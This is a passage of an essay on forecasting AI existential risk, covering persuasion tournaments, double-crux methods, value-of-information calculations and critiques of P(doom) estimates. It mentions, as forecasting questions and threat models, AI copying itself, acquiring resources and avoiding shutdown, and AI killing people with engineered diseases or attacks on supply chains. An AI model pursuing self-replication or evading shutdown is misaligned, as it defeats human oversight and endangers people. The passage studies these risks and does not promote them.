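| Human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids (final) | 0.004% | 0.004% |

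The AI rows include only AI experts. The last row shows that experts didn't simply give higher figures for everything. The two groups agreed where they had past data to work from.

Avital Morris, writing with the institute, says the organisers expected discussion to lead people to similar probabilities, but on the questions that had divided them most, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Extinction from AI is a partial exception. The gap between the medians fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio between them only fell from 12 to 8.

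Karger doesn't put much weight even on that. Concern might have fallen among experts because of the news at the time, and many of them dropped out. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If five experts said 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried left, the median would fall from 6% to 2% without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts distorted the final figures much, because people who stayed barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either.

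Numbers clearly didn't prevent these participants from arguing, since they explained their reasoning at great length, but their estimates hardly moved. If disagreement about P(doom) persists because people trade numbers and never hear each other's reasons, then requiring and rewarding reasons should have reduced it.

Defenders of numbers hope that exposing a disagreement will help people resolve it. People in the tournament looked hard for the causes of their disagreement, but it remained after four months. Every team had to give numbers, so we can't tell whether teams that only discussed causes would have understood each other better. Testing this would have required some teams to argue without numbers until the end.

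They could also have measured more than convergence, because a superforecaster who finished at 0.38% might have come to understand the case for 3% much better without changing the medians.

### What the participants argued about

The teams' written summaries show that they did discuss causes. According to Hadshar, they argued mainly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way to kill everyone. Sceptics wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. This is a strong point when extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors, but it matters little to whether AI could take power. The other side listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and pointed out that an AI might only need to succeed once.

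Disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. These figures differ from the main results because only some participants answered the survey.

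Karger read the discussion as it happened and found some exchanges excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Sometimes a copied number did take the place of an argument. An expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would ask why anybody should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they would go back and forth without making progress. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed their forecast.

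Participants later blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their reasoning. They also found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and never got to know their teammates, about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions, and doubted that comment threads could replace them. A third wondered whether dividing people into teams of experts and superforecasters had made both sides stubborn, which would fit Tajfel's finding that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

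### Why minds did not change

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation for the lack of movement that has more to do with psychology than with the website. They think it would be puzzling if participants were weighing faint clues about the distant future as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

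The paper offers two findings as support for the idea that people are more careful when they may soon have to face their mistakes. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

The first finding has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially will make fairly ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100, and may be careful about both. Karger himself told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. The evidence also covers only the worried side, and the sceptics were at least as reluctant to change their forecasts. That doesn't refute the original explanation, but using it only against people with a high P(doom)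 would be unfair.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by an alignment researcher who previously studied bias in intelligence analysis, argues that confirmation bias can affect several stages of thought, including which evidence people look for and how much they discount it. The bias therefore builds up over a long chain of reasoning, such as an argument about AI catastrophe. This applies to both sides, and requiring people to write out their reasons may even make the bias worse if they mostly write down reasons for what they already think.

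Earlier tournaments are consistent with the idea that feedback matters. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project benefited from working in collaborative teams, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They also learned the answers to their questions within months. Before the persuasion tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary tournaments badly suited to existential risk.

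The questions resolved so far haven't shown which side to trust about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long run.

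The disagreement may also have little to do with AI in particular. Participants who gave high probabilities to catastrophe from AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suspects this reflects an underlying belief about how fragile the world is. If so, a superforecaster and an expert could argue about AI for months without getting to the belief that divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to try to find such beliefs more systematically.

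Superforecasters and experts nevertheless both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks to humanity. The superforecasters did so despite thinking that nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put AI second in only one case, when the survey after the tournament asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything. Karger wondered whether the tournament had focused on the wrong thing, and whether people who disagree tenfold about the risk might readily agree on policies such as making companies liable for the harm their AI systems cause.

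## Turning a disagreement into testable questions

The organisers of the persuasion tournament wrote its questions themselves, so participants could argue for four months without anyone working out what evidence would change their minds. Double crux is a method for identifying such evidence. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed it for conversations between two people. Duncan Sabien, who worked there, described it on LessWrong in 2016.

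Suppose Priya thinks AI companies should let anyone download their most capable models, and Tom thinks they shouldn't. Each lists the beliefs behind their view and asks which ones, if false, would change their mind. Tom's main worry is that a novice could use such a model to make a dangerous virus. He would drop his objection if he learned that novices couldn't, so this belief is a crux for him. If Priya would change her mind on learning that they could, it is a crux for her too, and they have found a double crux. Instead of arguing about downloads, they can discuss whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, which somebody could test.

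Searching for a testable question is useful even when it fails. If Priya would favour downloads no matter how many novices made viruses, her real reason is something else, perhaps a fear that a few companies will control AI. The two of them can find this out without stating a probability.

### Putting numbers on a crux

P(doom) rarely depends on a single fact in this all-or-nothing way. Someone at 20% might go up a little after one discovery and down a little after another. The quantified form of the method allows for this. You choose a yes-or-no question that will be answered soon, then state how likely a "yes" is and what your P(doom) would be after each answer. Your present P(doom) must be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each answer is, as with Anna's estimates with and without strong regulation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues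 quote a forecaster who discovered this rule by accident, after putting the risk at 0.000001% and then guessing that there was a 50% chance of changing that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," the forecaster said, and raised it tenfold.

Rosenberg and colleagues, who work mostly at the Forecasting Research Institute, measure how good a crux is for one person by its value of information (VOI), which is how much that person expects the answer to change their belief. They measure the size of a change from an old probability q to a new one p with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

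D(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of this over the two answers:

VOI = P(yes) × D(P(doom | yes)‖P(doom)) + P(no) × D(P(doom | no)‖P(doom))

With logarithms in base 2, the result is in bits. Take someone at 20% who gives a crux even odds, and who would move to 30% after a "yes" and 10% after a "no". The two changes are worth 0.041 and 0.053 bits, so

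VOI = 0.5 × 0.041 + 0.5 × 0.053 = 0.047 bits

The most this person could learn from any question is 0.72 bits, which they would get by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux provides 6.5% of that. They would still be very unsure after either answer, even though 30% is three times as high as 10%.

An example in the report confirms that this is the same measure. Alice, also at 20%, gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would move to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives 0.015 bits, or 2.08% of the maximum, and Rosenberg and colleagues also report 2.08%. Their raw score is 0.0045, evidently because they use base-10 logarithms. On that scale the first example scores 0.014. They describe Alice's question as relatively good, and the even-odds crux scores about three times as high.

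People with a very low P(doom) can't expect the answer to any question to change it much. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise them to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Scores given as a percentage of the maximum possible therefore compare worried and unworried people more fairly than raw scores do.

### Whether an answer brings two people closer

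A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, the disagreement is

J(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a)

and the value of discrimination is

VOD = J now − [q × J after yes + (1 − q) × J after no]

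Here q is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes". The researchers get it by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A question with a positive score is a convergent crux, and one with a negative score is a divergent crux, which should move the two people's views further apart.

In the report's illustration, Alice has a P(doom) of 60% and Bob has one of 1%. Alice puts the chance of AGI at 99%, and Bob puts it at 1%. If AGI came, both would put P(doom) at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would fall to zero if AGI came and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. If the chance of AGI is set at 50%, as a compromise between their two estimates, the disagreement falls on average by about 0.5, or 40%.

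Alice and Bob can expect to converge because they disagree so much about the crux. Suppose two people gave it the same odds, and one would remain more worried than the other whatever the answer. Neither would expect their own figure to move on average, so the gap between them in percentage points would on average stay the same. A good convergent crux needs two people who agree about what each answer would mean but disagree about which answer to expect. Many long-running disputes about AI have the opposite pattern, in which people expect the same answer but disagree about what it would mean.

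### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The institute tested these ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

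The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The groups and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and an hour forecasting each of four.

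Both groups also forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians had begun to talk about AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the public or political response. One sceptic, citing "Wisdom of the crowds," doubled a forecast because most people's were higher.

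Scientists who try this in other fields don't often abandon their views either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, and about 24% said that nobody's had. About 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

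Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side wrote. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

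The table gives median forecasts for some of the candidate cruxes. For comparison, the groups' starting figures for catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
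| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

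Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five named researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. This needn't be blind deference, because if researchers whose reasoning you trust became much less worried, they would presumably have seen good evidence. But the question is nearly circular as a crux, because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

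It was also the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds, and to about 34% if they didn't. Both participants thought the second outcome was more likely. The sceptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way. By the study's measure, the pair should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together.

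For the median pair it would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, would say 0.22% after a "yes" and 0.196% after a "no". Yael, from the concerned group, would say 30.5% or 19.4%. Their gap is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22%, so the average gap afterwards is

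0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

or about one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap.)

A good crux can narrow a disagreement by reassuring the more worried person rather than by frightening the sceptics. For this pair, the expected convergence comes from the answer that would reassure Yael, and the frightening answer would widen the gap between them.

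Resolving one crux does little to settle a disagreement, but resolving several might do more. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of answers, so nobody knows how much of the gap could be closed by answering ten of these questions.

### How solid the conditional forecasts were

Conditional forecasts about the distant future are hard to make, and the participants' answers were sometimes unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters in succession, the second bigger than the first. Concerned participants' median risk of catastrophe if these disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. With more thought, they went from treating the disasters as a reason to worry more to treating them as a reason to worry less, perhaps because the disasters might shock governments into acting. Individual answers ranged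 from 6% to 90%.

Some participants gave forecasts they openly distrusted. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing instrumentally useful subgoals. A concerned participant gave figures for it, but said they depended so heavily on who judged the examples that the forecast was "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast". The study's researchers kept those figures in the data, but discarded 13 logically impossible conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total.

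People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would barely change their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

Writing down the conditional forecasts is still useful because it makes such inconsistencies visible. The median sceptic said that a finding of dangerous capabilities would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If evaluators announce such a finding and the sceptics stay at 0.1%, others can ask why they haven't changed their estimate.

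### Disagreements that aren't about AI

The two groups' best cruxes hardly overlapped, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this reflects a deeper disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future are usually wrong, and they wanted demonstrations. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought past technologies were a poor guide to machines more intelligent than people.

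Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought the same of the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

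The report describes the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This may reflect their temperament less than the position they were defending. As another commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come. A third commenter agreed but thought the problem remained, because long arguments about the future usually fail, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for predicting well. Nobody checked whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects, which would help show whether this is a general difference in worldview.

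The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, they surveyed everyone about the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the bad outcomes now included AI halving the human population or reducing average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
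| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. The last row implies a risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

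Much of the apparent 200-fold disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when the danger would come. Timing doesn't explain all of it. Even before 2100, the groups' estimates for the wider range of harms differed only about fivefold, but their estimates for AI deliberately causing extinction were 12% and 0.02%. Timing also matters in practice, since someone who expects the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations.

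Some sceptics didn't draw that conclusion. One compared a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity with a 25% chance, and wrote that both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Two people who agree that both risks are too high have less need to find the crux of their disagreement.

### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already tried to find a testable disagreement without a research team. In MIRI's late-2021 conversations, they debated at length how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy noticeably for several years before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with little warning. They looked hard for earlier events to which they would assign different odds, and found very few.

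One question was whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance of a gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and published the terms on LessWrong in February 2022. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

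Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so it counts as two-to-one evidence in his favour. For an observer who had thought each man equally likely to be right about the pace of progress, the odds go from 1 to 1 to

(1/1) × (0.16/0.08) = 2

or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have gone from 50% to 48%. Before the contest, the observer could expect to gain only about 0.011 bits, or 1% of what they needed to settle the matter.

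Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Because he said "at least", the result of the calculation is also a minimum. If he had meant 24%, the observer would move to 75%.

The effect on P(doom) is even smaller. Suppose the observer puts the risk at 60% if Yudkowsky is right about the pace and 30% if Christiano is. The medal raises their estimate only from 45% to 50%, even though it gave a clear result on a question that two of the field's best-known thinkers had struggled to find.

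### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

Critics can fairly ask whether anyone would have chosen a school mathematics contest as a test of existential risk without its fixed date and official marking scheme. Forecasters have long faced this criticism. Karger and colleagues mention the objection that early forecasting tournaments were games of "trivial pursuits", and describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be clearly answered soon are often of doubtful relevance, while answers to the most relevant questions may come too late.

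The adversarial collaboration provides good evidence for the charge. Six of its questions had no value of information for the median person in either group, including whether US growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before deployment. People often discuss both questions as though a lot depended on them.

Two of the six questions were about instrumental convergence. Both groups considered the idea important to the risk, but neither expected to learn anything from the testable versions. One participant thought published examples would be too easy to produce. Turning the idea into questions with deadlines removed much of what made it important.

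A momentous event can also provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Participants forecast whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, and neither group expected such a solution to change its view of the risk much.

Relevant questions, by contrast, are hard to resolve. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 2%, which makes it one of the most important events on the list. But the organisers would have had to rely on a panel chosen by the concerned group to decide whether it had happened, and the sceptics wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

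Karger and colleagues propose using clusters of questions, each related to the long-run outcome but as unrelated as possible to the others. Five independent results that each favoured Yudkowsky by two to one would take an undecided observer from 50% to 97%. But most measures of AI progress rise together, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one or two.

Better questions may also exist. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers used structured interviews with AI experts to produce questions about AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, only eight superforecasters judged them, and the new questions may still provide little information if the popular ones provided almost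 none.

### A trial that narrowed the range

A 2025 experiment tested Priya and Tom's question about novices. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use both the internet and AI models. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

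In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they came out. The median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 or doing $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of their initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the range of answers became notably narrower.

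This is more convergence than the adversarial collaboration achieved, probably for several reasons. The trial measured something close to the danger in question, and the outbreak forecast was for three years ahead instead of 77. Most people were also surprised in the same direction. These forecasters had seen a real result, whereas Blake and Yael could only guess how they would respond to one.

Parry and colleagues showed respondents each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, and the forecasts alone may have brought their estimates closer together. A control group that saw the forecasts without the trial results would have separated the two effects.

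The forecasters could also have converged on the wrong answer. About four people succeeded with AI and five without it, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from AI, and the trial used models from mid-2025. The forecasters treated the result as provisional. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

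## Whether the numbers can be justified or checked

The virus trial gave forecasters a real result close to the danger they were judging. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, so critics ask what could justify a P(doom) estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates have too little basis for governments to use them.

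They object to using these forecasts in public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. If it banned the release of AI models that anyone can download, "a forecaster said 10%" would not justify the ban to the people who lost out unless the forecaster could explain the 10%. A researcher who uses a P(doom) to decide what to work on doesn't owe anyone that explanation, although the argument might make the researcher trust the number less.

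### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The most familiar is to count past cases, as car insurers do. They concede that no forecast has an obviously correct reference class. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could look at failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

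Even plentiful data may not support an estimate of extinction risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity within 50 years. But the data cover only a thousandfold range of death tolls, while the extension covers a further ten-millionfold range. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

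Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much less certain than the asteroid models and doesn't help estimate whether people would keep control.

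Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the explanations participants wrote in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were the kind of speculation anyone might produce. One example was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave.

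Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that nobody can have a relevant track record that would justify trusting their unexplained judgement about extinction. You wouldn't believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if they were excellent at forecasting elections. Extinction is also too far off for forecasts of it to be checked, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mistakes about very rare events barely affect a forecaster's score.

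The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls P(doom) unfalsifiable, because no outcome could show that someone who said 30% was wrong. This is less true of extreme estimates with a deadline. If one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2040 and another gives 5%, survival past 2040 would be 19-to-1 evidence in favour of the second person. Extinction would be equally strong evidence for the first, but nobody would be around to record it, so only high estimates can be publicly discredited.

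### Yudkowsky's rule

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky made a broader objection that also covers private reasoning. His rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers," and he thinks people should usually leave a gut feeling as it is instead of turning it into a probability. He argues that the brain has good ways of handling uncertainty without putting it into words, and gives the example of a fielder who would drop the ball if he stopped to work out a probability for each patch of grass.

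Yudkowsky's main example was a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that the safety calculations were wrong, and at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world if they were. Yudkowsky did not object to the argument when it was put in words, but he thought the numbers gave it undeserved authority. He also thought they wrongly suggested that another physics paper could lower the risk, when the speaker could have said the same about any paper. He would rather have debated a general rule against physics experiments that nobody can prove safe, since that would have prompted people to think of past cases.

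He wrote that the speaker would have made up the same numbers whatever physicists had published and, apparently as a joke, gave this a 75% probability. One commenter had assumed from the rest of the essay that he was more certain, and so found the figure informative.

In the comments on *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, the economist Robin Hanson rejected the rule that people should give figures only when their reasoning starts from numbers. He objected that most reasoning about society doesn't, so the rule would forbid figures for nearly all of it. He preferred to make up a number and change it as soon as it conflicted with his others. "Being forced to pick numbers can be a great and powerful discipline," he wrote, because it helps people find their errors.

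That directly defends forcing, but someone who gives only a P(doom) has no other numbers to check it against. Hanson also thought anchoring was the biggest problem. Another commenter replied that people who can't overcome it would do better not to make up the first number.

Yudkowsky agreed that numbers can expose contradictions, but he cared more about being right than being consistent. He admitted that his own judgments about the Large Hadron Collider conflicted. He was less worried about the collider than he would be about a lottery with a 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, yet he doubted that he could make a million claims as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once.

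### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about rare events with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

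The numbers are so large because F and G are forecasting different events. One of them may get easier questions, and that luck takes a very long time to even out. If they forecast the same events, as people in a tournament can, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and the numbers change a great deal.

Let q be G's minimum, 0.01, and let p be a true probability below it. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about q − p on G. If it does happen, F falls behind by ln(q/p). F's average advantage on the event is therefore about

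(q − p) − p × ln(q/p)

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this is q²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. The average squared difference between their scores is also about q²/4, so the standard deviation is about q/2, or 0.005. For 95% confidence, F's expected lead after n forecasts must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that lead, which gives

n = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

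or about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score, instead of a trillion.

Even 100,000 questions is far out of reach, since the Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered 380 in four years. Tournaments of ordinary size have trouble detecting even much larger differences in skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, on a set of 50 questions, a forecaster whose answers contain a good deal of random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

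A test limited to events with a true probability below 1% would need only about 1,000 questions. Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 events are that rare, and the rest don't help distinguish F from G. Large errors take even fewer questions to catch. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have one-in-a-million chances. If 1% were right, at least one would happen 95% of the time, but almost certainly none will.

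Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events undetectable, though they are right about tournaments of ordinary questions. They could also reply that a test of rare events would have to use events like lightning strikes and insect stings, and that someone who estimates those well may have no special skill at judging AI.

### The first 38 answers

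The persuasion tournament offered a partial check on its participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Those answers showed no link between participants' accuracy and their views about the long run, but 38 is too few to rule out a modest one.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

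The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Doing well on those questions doesn't make the rules a good guide to 2100, since nobody would be alive to see a prediction of no extinction fail.

The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the mathematical olympiad.

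| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because language models were improving faster than expected at nearly everything. Multiplying their ratios, which gives 65-to-1 evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, therefore overstates the evidence. Together, the results may provide little more evidence than one of them alone, which would be 2 or 4 to 1.

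Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture from the air was about 30 times too high, and experts' was about twice that. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only about AI. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be enthusiastic about their own field.

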